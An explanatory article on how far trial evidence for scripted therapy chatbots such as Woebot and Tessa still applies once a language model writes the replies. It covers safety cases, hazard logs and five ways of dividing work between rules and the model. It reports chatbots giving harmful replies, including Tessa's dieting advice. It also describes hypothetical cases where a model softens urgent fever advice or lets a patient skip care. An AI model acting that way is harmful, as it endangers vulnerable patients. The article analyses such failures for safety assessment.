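# When a clinically tested protocol runs on a general language model: which evidence still applies

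## What a safety case is and what changes when a language model delivers the protocol

Some health software treats people by following a fixed procedure, such as a rule for setting an insulin dose or a course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment in which patients learn to notice and test their negative thoughts. Such a procedure is a validated protocol if researchers have tested it on patients in a given form. Until recently, most of these products were scripted systems, in which people wrote every output in advance and fixed rules chose among them. Developers now run the same protocols on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and compose their replies word by word. They often cite the older trials as evidence for the new product.

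Woebot, a CBT chatbot from the US company Woebot Health, has existed in both a scripted version and one that uses an LLM. They differ in how they restate a user's problem for the user to confirm. In the scripted version, software sorts the user's message into categories and repeats them back in a prewritten sentence. A sample published by Woebot Health includes the categories "feeling low and problems with relationships" and ends with the question "Am I hearing you correctly?" For a 2023 trial, the company had an LLM write the reply at this step. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a user typed that the day had been stressful and then answered a question with "I'm depressed." The model's reply was "It sounds like the stress of the day has left you feeling down", with a request to confirm it, and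 the user answered, "Pretty much."

Both replies serve the same purpose, and the LLM's is arguably better because it connects the mood to its cause. But no writer or clinician had read the LLM's reply before the user did.

### How a scripted system works

At Woebot Health, writers drafted everything the scripted chatbot could send and clinicians reviewed it. For programs with a clinical purpose, staff also rated the lines for fidelity, meaning how closely the whole body of interactions followed the best evidence-based treatment. The lines sit in a branching structure that resembles a very large decision tree. Users type freely, so the program needs some way to get from their words to a branch, and here it uses machine learning. A classifier, trained on messages that people have labelled, assigns each new message to one of a fixed set of categories, and the category determines which line comes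 next. The classifier can pick the wrong category, but it cannot add a line. Scientific American described both Woebot and its competitor Wysa in these terms, as programs that choose among texts clinicians have already approved. (The market has since moved: according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, the Woebot app closed in 2025 and Wysa now mixes generated text into a rule-based framework.)

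Because the list of lines is finite, a reviewer can read all of it before release. This helps, but it doesn't show whether each line will suit the message it answers. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reviewed transcripts of Tessa, a mostly scripted chatbot that took women at risk of an eating disorder through eight conversations about body image, food and exercise. Tessa asked users to list things that made them feel good about themselves. One wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, and the prewritten reply was "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user, asked for a small healthy-eating goal, typed "Don't eat" and was praised for her hard work. Both replies were harmful only in response to those messages, and a reviewer can't check every such combination in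 advance because nobody can list everything users will type.

The team could repair the script. Seven reviewers read more than 150,000 messages, which took them at most 60 hours over six months. They replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and used a tone detector to choose gentler lines when a user's answer was unhappy. They also replaced the pat on the back with thanks for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues admit that the new line still didn't address the user's plan not to eat, but after the change no later user could receive the old line.

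### How a language model composes a reply

An LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time rather than choosing from a list of prewritten lines. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick normally involves chance, and developers control how much with a setting called the temperature. At higher values, unlikely tokens turn up more often, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Cohere, a company that sells access to LLMs, tells its customers that the same prompt may produce different outputs.

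Language models usually still give varying responses to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though that setting should prevent it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which engineers sent one model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The responses vary because computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a busy server, the order depends on how many other people's requests the machine is handling at that moment. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical, but processing was slower. In a speed test on a smaller model,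 a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, 2026) measured similar variation in every model tested, except where a token was almost certain or almost ruled out. In a conversation, the small differences build up because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models were still highly unreliable over several turns with the temperature at zero.

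Randomness is only part of the difference between the two kinds of software. Even if a developer accepts slower responses to make the model perfectly repeatable, a patient can still type a sentence that no one has typed before and get a reply that no one has read. Repeatability helps a tester reproduce a fault, but it doesn't provide a complete list of possible replies to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, writes of products with "unbounded outputs for a set of inputs".

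Developers steer the model mainly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that their software places before the conversation each time it calls the model. These instructions can be very specific. Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models include which web page to recommend to people who want advice on writing prompts. In the LLM version of Woebot, every prompt included rules, written with clinicians' guidance, that told the model not to diagnose or give medical advice, and to apologise and repeat the request if it could not answer. A developer can also put a whole treatment protocol into a system prompt, which the model processes as text along with whatever the patient types. An instruction only changes how likely each reply is, whereas a branch in a scripted system allows only the scripted reply. Developers therefore add guardrails, which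 check what goes into or comes out of the model, and some let the model interpret messages but not write replies, as *AI at Woebot Health* (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023) describes.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022), regulators first used safety cases in the nuclear industry, and railways, petrochemical plants and the military adopted them later. The paper compares a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, which explains why the findings justify the conclusion. It also distinguishes a compliance check, which shows that a product meets certain technical standards, from a safety case, which has to show that the developer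 understood the relevant risks and dealt with them well enough.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave unwritten because it often seems obvious.

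The developer of a scripted chatbot for adults with mild depression, who use it alone at home, claims that it will never send them a method of self-harm. The evidence is a signed record that clinicians read every line in the chatbot's database and found no such method. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that the chatbot can send only lines from the database. If an LLM writes the replies instead, the record is still accurate, but the argument for the same claim no longer holds because the chatbot can send sentences that are not in the database. Someone who checks only whether the evidence is genuine will not notice that the argument has failed.

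Lee and colleagues note that safety cases were developed for systems that produce the same outputs from the same inputs and whose design changes only when someone decides to change it. An LLM breaks both assumptions, the second because the model often belongs to another company, which may update it without notice.

In health software, a safety case rests on a hazard log, a running list of the ways the product could contribute to harm. Each entry gives the hazard's causes, an estimate of how severe and how likely the harm is, the controls that reduce the risk, and the risk that remains. Tessa's "Don't eat" exchange would make a typical entry. The hazard is that the program praises a plan to restrict food, and the cause is that one fixed reply follows every answer. The control is neutral wording. The remaining risk is that the program still doesn't respond to the plan itself.

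England has made this way of working a national standard in two parts. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the hospital, general practice or other care organisation that uses it. Both are needed because a product that is safe in a supervised clinic may not be safe on a patient's phone at night, and only the deploying organisation knows where it will be used. Under DCB0129 the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists what the job may involve, including running workshops to identify hazards, judging whether the evidence shows that risks are under control, and reviewing the hazard log and the safety case report. The manufacturer must then give that report to the deploying organisation,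 so an assessor in an English hospital can ask to see the argument as well as the conclusion. NHS guidance contrasts this with ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, which lets manufacturers keep their risk files private.

It is less clear how much weight the standards carry for an LLM product. The versions in force date from 2018, when their scope widened to include medical devices, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). Health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than compliance. Parliament has since provided for a stricter duty, which future revisions will probably use. NHS England concedes in its review that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of artificial intelligence. A consultation on revising them closed in September 2026.

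### Safety and effectiveness

Safety is about whether a product harms people, and effectiveness is about whether it makes them better. An app that played birdsong to people with depression would probably be safe but do very little for them. Trials of therapy software are mostly designed to measure effectiveness, while a safety case is about harm, so the old trials may seem to have little to do with the safety case.

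A treatment that does not work can do harm. The FDA's 2024 rule on software that treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder lists "Ineffective treatment leading to worsening or uncontrolled symptoms" among the risks to health (Federal Register, 2024). FDA slides list much the same risk for behavioural therapy software, and the controls for it include clinical performance data as well as software testing. People who use a therapy app believe that they are in treatment. If the app does nothing for them, they may put off looking for something else while the illness gets worse, even if the app never sends them a bad sentence.

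Loss of effect is harder to spot when an LLM delivers the protocol. A CBT chatbot could be kind, fluent and never offensive, yet tend to let the conversation drift before the patient has written down a negative thought and tested it. Reviewers looking for dangerous replies would pass every transcript, even though the patients had missed the part of the protocol that was meant to help them. Loss of effect therefore belongs in the hazard log, and a low count of harmful replies is not a control for it.

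### What the trials tested

Tessa's later history shows how trial evidence can fail to apply to a product. Randomised trials had found the chatbot effective, according to *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, and the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, featured it on its website. Then Sharon Maxwell, who had been in treatment for an eating disorder, tried it. CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?* reported that Tessa suggested she cut her calorie intake and measure her body composition with a skinfold caliper. The charity then took the chatbot down.

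Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, told CBS News that her team had built a closed system, which could give only advice its programmers had anticipated. She thought that Cass, the technology company running the software, had probably added generative features to its platform and that these had ended up in Tessa. Cass did not respond to the broadcaster's requests for comment, so the cause remains unproven. If she is right, the trial results were still true of the program that was tested, but the website was no longer running that program.

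There is some empirical evidence that how a developer sets up a model affects safety, separately from the choice of model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports a test of 34 LLMs on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. The conditions differed in whether the model had reference material and how it got that material. On every safety measure, the condition accounted for more of the variation than the model family did. Answering these questions is very different from delivering therapy, so the result applies only loosely here.

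Patients in a trial of a scripted product received the protocol in specific sentences, in an order fixed by branching rules, with a specific classifier selecting what came next. A developer who moves to an LLM can keep the protocol unchanged and still change most of this delivery. How far the old results apply to the new product depends on which of them came from the protocol's content and which from the way the software delivered it.

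## List what the original trial showed and what each finding depended on

The claim "A randomised trial showed that this chatbot reduces depression" combines several findings. Researchers compared particular people, who used the program for a particular time, with people who got something else. To work out what still holds after a move to an LLM, an assessor needs to write each finding on its own line, with its numerical result, and then list the features that could have produced it. A feature belongs on the list if changing it might have changed the result and the trial can't rule that out.

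For therapy software, most of what matters falls under eight headings: clinical content, order of steps, exact wording, amount of use, population, comparator, usability and adverse events. Population and comparator are easy to forget because they are features of the trial and can't be found by inspecting the product.

### The 2017 Woebot trial

Woebot's first trial is a good example because the paper is short and describes the software in detail. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. They recruited through social media pages for a US university community. A computer assigned 34 people to use Woebot for two weeks and 36 to a free ebook, *Depression in College Students*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health.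 Both groups filled in online questionnaires at the start and again two to three weeks later.

The main result came from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. After adjustment for starting scores, the Woebot group averaged 11.14 at the end and the ebook group 13.67. Dividing this gap of about two and a half points by the spread of scores gives a Cohen's d of 0.44. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect. Both averages fall in the questionnaire's band for moderate depression, so the typical Woebot user still had symptoms, though milder ones than the typical ebook reader. The P value is .017 in the results section and .01 in the abstract. Both support the same conclusion, but a safety case should cite the figure from the full results.

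Woebot showed no advantage over the ebook on anxiety. Its users ended with slightly higher scores on the anxiety questionnaire than the ebook readers (17.35 against 16.84), a difference well within chance. Among people who finished the study, anxiety fell in both groups. A developer's claim that Woebot users became less anxious would therefore be true but misleading.

Twelve of the 70 participants (17%) supplied no data at the end. The dropout rate was 9% in the Woebot group and 31% in the ebook group. (Those percentages imply about 14 people, not 12, so the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent.) The researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates, assuming that the data they had could account for who dropped out. The true gap between the groups is smaller than the published one if some ebook readers left because they felt better, and larger if they left because they felt worse.

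Participants knew which treatment they had and scored their own symptoms. Nobody checked whether the improvement lasted. The team did not register the trial publicly, so outsiders can't compare the published outcomes with a plan filed beforehand. One of the three authors, Alison Darcy, founded the company. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe the evidence of benefit as preliminary.

### The features behind each finding

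The clinical content came from published CBT self-help material. Woebot taught it through short videos and word games about cognitive distortions, which are habitual errors of thinking such as treating one failure as proof of general failure. The trial can't show that this material caused the fall in depression, because the two groups differed in both what they learned and how they learned it. The ebook given to the other group explained depression and its treatments but didn't teach CBT. Fitzpatrick and colleagues note this limitation and suggest that a later trial compare the chatbot with an interactive online CBT course. Without that comparison, a developer who keeps the CBT but replaces the conversation doesn't know how much of the 0.44 effect would remain.

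A decision tree set the order of steps and stayed the same for every participant throughout the study. Conversations opened with questions about what the user was doing and their mood, followed by a lesson. The user's mood could change the steps. For example, a user who reported feeling anxious was offered help with whatever was causing the anxiety. Nobody received the lessons in a different order, so the trial does not show how much the ordering contributed to the depression result.

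The trial also doesn't establish how much the bot's wording contributed to its effect. A user who reported loneliness received a prewritten expression of sympathy that ended "I guess we all feel a little lonely sometimes". Seven users named the bot's empathy or personality as the best thing about it, and nine named the sense of accountability they got from its daily check-ins. These comments show that users liked how the bot delivered its content, but not that this relieved anyone's depression, and the sample was too small to formally test what produced the effect.

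Participants checked in an average of 12 times over the two weeks (range 8 to 18). Conversations lasted between 90 seconds and 10 minutes, so an average user spent about 20 minutes to two hours with the program. Woebot sustained this use by messaging each person every day or every other day. The researchers had removed identities from the usage data, so they couldn't test whether people who used it more improved more. In a systematic review, Grayek found no current standard for measuring adherence in trials of medical software and warned that uneven use can bias estimates of effectiveness in either direction. Someone who talks to an LLM version for an hour every night gets more treatment than anyone in the 2017 trial did.

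The trial tested students who saw a flyer and volunteered. They were on average 22 years old, two-thirds were women, and most were white. The paper calls them a nonclinical population, meaning that the team did not recruit them as patients, yet nearly half scored in the moderately severe or severe range for depression at the start. The trial did not specifically test either diagnosed patients or people who are only a little low, though a developer could misread the label as describing one or the other.

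An effect size depends on the comparator as much as on the treatment. Woebot's d of 0.44 measures its advantage over an ebook that people may have opened just once. Only 13 of them left comments detailed enough to suggest that they had read it.

In a separate randomised trial, four weeks of Woebot reduced depression no less than a standard clinician-led CBT group, according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a 2025 review. Other developers compare their chatbots with a waiting list, which is usually easier to beat. Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, found no unified approach to choosing a control, so two products with the same d may have been tested against very different controls.

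The usability results are the trial's most direct evidence about the software itself. Users rated their overall satisfaction with Woebot at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the ebook. When the researchers asked for the worst thing about Woebot, ten people said it failed to understand them or became confused by unexpected answers, and four said it got stuck in loops. Both the ratings and the complaints concern Woebot's particular way of interpreting messages and routing users through a decision tree.

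### What became of Woebot

The name Woebot covered several programs. *Next-Generation Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, a 2025 review, lists the one in the 2017 trial as version 1.0.1. A later version for teenagers added material from interpersonal psychotherapy and dialectical behaviour therapy. *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* compared that version with a waiting list. *Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes* describes an eight-week program for adults that used a similar mixture of therapies. A program for depression after childbirth received the FDA's breakthrough designation in 2021, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation speeds up review but does not authorise sale.

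In October 2024, a Woebot Health booklet for clinicians still described a "structured rule-based approach as opposed to Generative AI", although the company had tested an LLM version in its 2023 trial. The company retired the app on 30 June 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Darcy blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's marketing requirements. The article adds that the agency had given developers no guidance on testing products that use LLMs. A team of nine stayed on to build a product that would avoid FDA oversight.

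Research on Woebot is still coming out, although the app is no longer available. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* reports a trial in which people used it for eight weeks. The most direct way to find out whether a new version works as well as the old one is to run them side by side, so a developer who plans to rely on an old trial should keep a working copy of the version used in it.

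### When two versions count as one treatment

Statisticians have a precise condition for treating two versions as the same thing. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, explain it with surgery. Suppose that three surgeons perform the same operation. Each patient has three possible outcomes, one for each surgeon, though only one of them ever happens. Researchers may speak of "the effect of surgery" as a single thing if every patient would have fared the same with any of the three. In symbols, the condition is

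Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k′)

for every person j and every pair of versions k and k′ of treatment a, where Y is the outcome. The name for it is treatment variation irrelevance. Randomisation doesn't make it true. A coin toss can decide who has surgery, but it can't make the surgeons equally skilled.

For Woebot, a is "CBT from a chatbot", k is the 2017 script and k′ is a version in which an LLM writes the replies. The condition holds for depression if each user would finish with the same PHQ-9 score with either version. Nobody can observe this directly, because a person goes through the same two weeks only once, but evidence can make it more or less believable.

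VanderWeele and Hernan note that the version of a treatment may matter for one outcome but not another. If the script and the LLM both explain cognitive distortions correctly, users may learn the same amount from each, but the number who receive a harmful reply may differ. This section separates the findings because each needs its own argument for why the change of version doesn't affect it.

When the condition fails, a trial still measures the average effect of the versions that people received, in the proportions in which they received them. For example, an operation's survival rate is informative to a patient who will get one of the three surgeons who produced it, but it doesn't cover a fourth surgeon who joins the hospital later. Everyone in the Woebot group used the same decision tree and nobody received text from an LLM, so reanalyzing the 2017 data can't yield an estimate for an LLM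 version. A new trial of an LLM product would average over all the different conversations participants had with the model, so variety alone doesn't make the product untestable.

A developer might reasonably object that the condition is too strict, since every treatment varies in some way. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop early and mothers who continue for months, with possibly different effects on a baby's weight. VanderWeele and Hernan accept that clinical trials can't eliminate such variation entirely. A claim about average benefit requires only that the two versions have the same average outcome in the population concerned. But an LLM that helped most users slightly more than the script and pushed a few into a crisis could produce the same mean PHQ-9 score as the script, so a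 safety case has to address the harm to those few users.

### Why generic drugs are an easier case

To sell a generic drug in the United States, a company generally shows that it is bioequivalent to the original instead of repeating the original trials of whether the drug works. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) uses the statute's definition of bioequivalence, which requires that the rate and extent of absorption not differ significantly from those of the original at the same dose and under similar conditions. In the usual study, healthy volunteers take both products in random order and give a series of blood samples after each. The researchers compare the drug's peak concentration and the area under the concentration curve, which reflects total exposure. If both agree closely enough, the company can rely on the original's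 evidence. Such a study is bridging evidence, a smaller new study meant to show that older results still hold after a change.

The method works because the two tablets contain the same active ingredient. Their coating or filler may differ, but for a drug that acts through the bloodstream, those differences matter mainly if they change how much of it reaches the blood and how fast. A blood test can therefore show whether these differences are likely to affect the outcome. The FDA recommends the method only for products where the amount of drug in the bloodstream is a suitable guide. The regulations also allow trials that compare clinical outcomes, but rank them lower for accuracy, sensitivity and reproducibility.

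Conversations have no accepted equivalent of blood concentration for measuring a patient's exposure to treatment. *Introducing Digital Pharmacometrics* (Lakhan, 2025) notes this gap and proposes creating such a measure. The paper distinguishes the digital dose, which is the sessions a program prescribes, from digital exposure, which is what the patient actually experiences. Developers could then compare exposure before and after a software update, much as generic drug manufacturers compare blood levels. Lakhan works for the software company Click Therapeutics and has a financial stake in it. The paper is an editorial with hypothetical examples, and it contains no data showing that two versions with equal exposure would have equal effects.

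Two conversations can match on every measure a developer usually has and still affect the patient differently. A developer can count minutes or completed lessons, or ask patients about working alliance, their sense of trust and shared goals with whoever is treating them. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* measured alliance in Woebot users a few days after they signed up. But someone who writes "everyone hates me" may trust a chatbot more for agreeing, whereas CBT would have them test the thought. A fidelity rating, which scores how closely the chatbot follows the protocol, should catch that, but it can stand in for the outcome only if closer adherence makes patients better. Insulin dosing is easier to test because a tester can at least compare the doses that two versions recommend.

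### What an absence of reported harm can show

Fitzpatrick and colleagues don't report a count of adverse events, so readers can't assume there were none. Woebot automatically gave helpline numbers to users who mentioned suicidal thoughts, self-harm or long-standing depression, and told them that a psychologist was monitoring the situation, though not in real time. These precautions don't show how many people got worse. The Woebot group improved on average on the PHQ-9, which includes a question about suicidal thoughts, but an average improvement doesn't rule out that someone got worse.

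Trials of health software often report little about harm. *Behaviour change techniques in eHealth interventions for older, frail, or sarcopenic adults* found that 34 studies reported adverse events inconsistently, and that none explicitly described safety monitoring beyond oversight by the researchers. When a paper reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, in how many people, and for how long.

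The number of people studied limits what even a thorough search for harm can establish. If a harm strikes each user independently with probability p, the chance that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on the risk is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is the largest risk still reasonably compatible with observing no harm. For all but very small n, that limit is close to 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives this shortcut under its usual name, the rule of three.

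If an arm of 35 people has no events, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/35, or 8.6% (8.2% by the exact calculation). For Woebot's arm of 34, the limit would be 8.8% if the researchers had looked for the harm in everyone and found none. A limit of 1% requires 300 people without an event, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000.

According to Woebot Health's 2024 booklet, 1.5 million people had used the app. A harm that affected one user in a thousand would have reached about 1,500 of them, but would have had about a 97% chance of not appearing among 34 people. The limit also applies only to the harm that researchers looked for, over the two weeks of the trial, in people like the participants. It extends to an LLM version only if the versions condition holds for that harm.

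For the 2017 trial, the findings and the features behind them are as follows.

| Heading | What the trial found | What the finding depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical content | Lower depression scores than the ebook group (11.14 against 13.67, d = 0.44); no advantage on anxiety | CBT lessons in short videos and word games, combined with the chat that delivered them |
| Order of steps | No separate result | One fixed decision tree, with questions about context and mood before each lesson |
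| Exact wording | Seven users named empathy or personality as the best feature; no separate effect on depression | Prewritten replies matched to the user's reported mood |
| Amount of use | 12 check-ins on average; no test of whether more use helped more | Messages every day or two, conversations of 90 seconds to 10 minutes, a two-week course |
| Population | Results for 70 volunteers aged 18 to 28, nearly half with moderately severe or severe symptoms | Recruitment through a US university community's social media pages |
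| Comparator | A lead of about 2.5 points on the PHQ-9; dropout of 9% against 31% | An ebook without CBT lessons or reminders, and statistical estimates for missing answers |
| Usability | Satisfaction of 4.3 against 3.4 out of 5; ten complaints about misunderstanding and four about loops | The software that interpreted messages, the suggested replies and the routes through the tree |
| Adverse events | No count reported | Prewritten replies, automatic helpline numbers, delayed monitoring by a psychologist, 34 users over two weeks |

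## Find out what the model is allowed to decide

In the 2017 version of Woebot, fixed rules decided what came next and people had written every sentence. A developer who moves to an LLM may give the model one or both of those jobs, and you can't tell which from a label such as "hybrid" or from the name of the software platform. For example, developers can use GARDE-Chat, a University of Utah platform, to build a chatbot that is rule-based, LLM-based or a mixture. *A Chatbot to Meet Parents' Information Needs* describes a chatbot built on GARDE-Chat to explain newborn screening results. It is fully scripted because LLMs sometimes give false answers or go beyond their intended scope.

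Most products fit one of five arrangements or combine several. To see how they differ, suppose a woman having chemotherapy at home has a thin tube running from her arm to a large vein near her heart. She has to flush it regularly with heparin to prevent clots. She writes to her hospital's chatbot, "I flushed my line an hour ago and now I can't stop shivering."

*Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for such patients at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. Its fever protocol is to ask for the patient's temperature and, if it is above 38°C, tell her to seek medical attention immediately.

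### 1. The model interprets the message and people write the replies

The LLM only picks from a fixed list of categories. For this patient it should pick "fever after heparin flush", and the rules then send a prewritten question about her temperature. If she answers "38 and a bit", the LLM turns that into "above 38°C: yes" and the rules send the prewritten advice.

A reviewer can still read every line and trace every path from a recorded answer to a reply. When there are too many paths for a person to trace, a computer can check them. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks the replies of mental health chatbots. An LLM answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the user has mentioned a lethal means. Rules settled by two trainee clinical psychologists then turn sixteen such facts into a verdict. The team's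 software checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

But the LLM supplies fifteen of the sixteen facts, and nobody can list all the conversations it will have to extract them from. The team revised the rules and reworded the questions to the LLM, then tried the old and new versions on 500 prompts that sounded risky but that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless. The share of replies that the guardrail blocked rose from 6% to 16%. When the team ran the old facts through the new rules, only one of the 500 outcomes changed, so most of the increase came from rewording the questions. Checking every combination of facts can't detect this kind of problem, because the check starts after the LLM has extracted the facts.

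The error to look for is an approved line sent to the wrong patient. For example, the LLM might classify the woman's shivering as feeling cold and send her advice about blankets that is sound but meant for someone else. Tessa made such errors without an LLM, and testing on real conversations reduced them. After many of the repairs, Chan and colleagues found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines that users wrote.

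### 2. The model rewords prewritten replies

Rules choose the line as before, and the LLM rephrases it to suit the conversation. The approved line might be "Your temperature is above 38°C. Seek medical attention immediately." The patient might read, "That sounds miserable! You're a little over 38, so it's worth getting checked soon." The rules chose the right advice, but the LLM's rephrasing removed the urgency, which can't happen when the system sends approved lines unchanged.

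Reviewers can still check every source line and the rules that choose it, but they can only sample the rewordings. Software can also check each message for a particular number or phrase before it goes out. This check is reliable but doesn't prove much, since "No need to come in just because you're over 38" would pass a check for "38".

A second LLM could judge whether the meaning has survived, but it also makes errors. Lyu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 apply a rule that some replies must include a crisis resource. Sixty-five replies already gave the US emergency or crisis number, but the model flagged 55 of them as still needing a crisis resource. When the researchers asked it directly whether those 55 replies contained one, it answered yes for 54.

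*Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health*, a review, reports that Wysa uses LLMs to "select or phrase" responses within a framework of clinician-vetted material. An assessor should ask where the LLM selects responses and where it phrases them, because only phrasing changes the vetted wording. A developer who only wants variety can have the LLM produce rewordings in advance for clinicians to approve, so that patients get only vetted text.

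### 3. A flowchart fixes the next step and the model words it

The software tracks the patient's place in the protocol with a state machine. Each state is a step, such as asking for a temperature, and fixed rules determine which step follows each answer. The LLM gets the current step and writes the message for it. It can acknowledge that the patient is frightened before it asks for her temperature, but it can't move her to a different step.

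The chatbot in Seoul has 30 state machines, with 130 states and 72 points where the path depends on a yes or no. A tester can check them all and confirm that a recorded temperature above 38°C always leads to the advice to seek help. The LLM has slightly less freedom than this arrangement permits, because in each state it is given a clinical message to put into everyday language.

However, the LLM also makes decisions before and during the protocol. It matches the patient's first message to one of the 30 state machines and gives a confidence score. If the score is below 0.8, no state machine starts, and the LLM writes a response from passages that the software retrieves from the hospital's educational materials. Once a state machine is running, keyword rules interpret simple answers and the LLM interprets the rest. If the LLM classes an answer as unclear, the state machine stops and the LLM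 again writes a response from retrieved passages. A woman who replies "I don't own a thermometer" could therefore drop out of the fever protocol when she needs it.

Lee and colleagues asked three nurses, each with at least ten years' experience of these catheters, to compare three versions of the chatbot on 43 questions derived from real patients' inquiries. All three versions used GPT-4o-mini with extra training on catheter dialogues. The first had no additions, the second added retrieval from the hospital's materials, and the third added both retrieval and the state machines. For 34 of the questions, at least two nurses preferred the third version. It scored 4.67 out of 5 for giving patients something they could act on, but its efficiency score was 3.33, compared with 4.00 for the first version. One nurse complained of a long exchange that ended with contact details.

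The result is encouraging but limited. No patients took part, and although nobody told the nurses which version was which, they may have recognized the third by its longer exchanges. The version with retrieval but no state machines scored only 1.67 for accuracy, the lowest of the three. This is a concern because the preferred version falls back on the same retrieval system whenever the LLM is unsure. The paper leaves measuring how often this happens to future work.

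This arrangement introduces a new error, in which the software's record doesn't match the conversation. The record may show that the chatbot asked for a temperature when the LLM wrote "Do you feel very hot?", so that a "yes" counts as a reading above 38°C. The LLM may also add advice that isn't in any state, such as taking paracetamol and resting, which could bring the fever down without treating an infection. Testers can find these errors only by reading a sample of conversations.

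### 4. A scripted core has a question-and-answer channel beside it

In this arrangement, the patient follows a fixed program and can also ask questions that an LLM answers. QuitBot, a stop-smoking app in the same review as Wysa, has a scripted 42-day program and a library of prewritten answers. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 answers questions the library doesn't cover.

The core is as easy to check as before, provided that nothing in the channel can change its records. Testers can check only a sample of the channel's responses. A message may also now go to the wrong half of the product. If the woman reports her shivering in the core, it prompts her for her temperature, but if she types the same sentence into the question box, she may get a fluent explanation of why people shiver, and the fever protocol won't start.

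Coen, Del Fiol and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results*, planned a product of this kind for a screening program in South Carolina. An existing scripted chatbot, Genetic Risk Assessment for Cancer Education (GRACE), would deliver the essential information, and GPT-4 would answer open questions. (Other health programs share the name. The one in *Promoting Family Communication for Cascade Cancer Genetic Testing With Relational Agent Role-Play* is fully scripted, and *A Hybrid Rule- and Large Language Model–Based Embodied Voice Assistant (GRACE)* describes one that mixes predefined and generated replies.)

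The team tested only the LLM. Eight experts rated its answers to 14 questions, considering two fictional patients with an inherited high risk of cancer. The average was 3.86 out of 5. The lowest score, 3.25, was for accuracy about the screening program itself, even though the developers had given the LLM the program's own descriptions and frequently asked questions. Coen and colleagues suggest moving such facts into the script, which makes sense because they are the same for everyone. The team had not yet connected the script to the LLM, so the ratings don't measure whether a question would reach the right one.

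Tessa seems to have become a product of this kind without the charity's knowledge. According to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Michiel Rauws, founder of the chatbot's operator, Cass, said a 2022 systems upgrade had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. This makes Fitzsimmons-Craft's explanation of the dieting advice more likely. Rauws said the charity's contract covered the change, but the charity's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it and the charity would not have agreed.

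### 5. The protocol is an instruction and the model runs the session

The developer writes the protocol into the system prompt, and no other software tracks the steps. The LLM will probably ask the shivering woman for her temperature, as the prompt tells it to. If she answers, "38.4, but I feel better now and I really don't want to go in," the LLM may insist that she go in, or it may agree that she can wait until morning.

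A reviewer can read the whole prompt but can check only a sample of what the LLM does with it. The LLM can now skip a step, treat an unfinished step as finished, or abandon a step because the patient objects.

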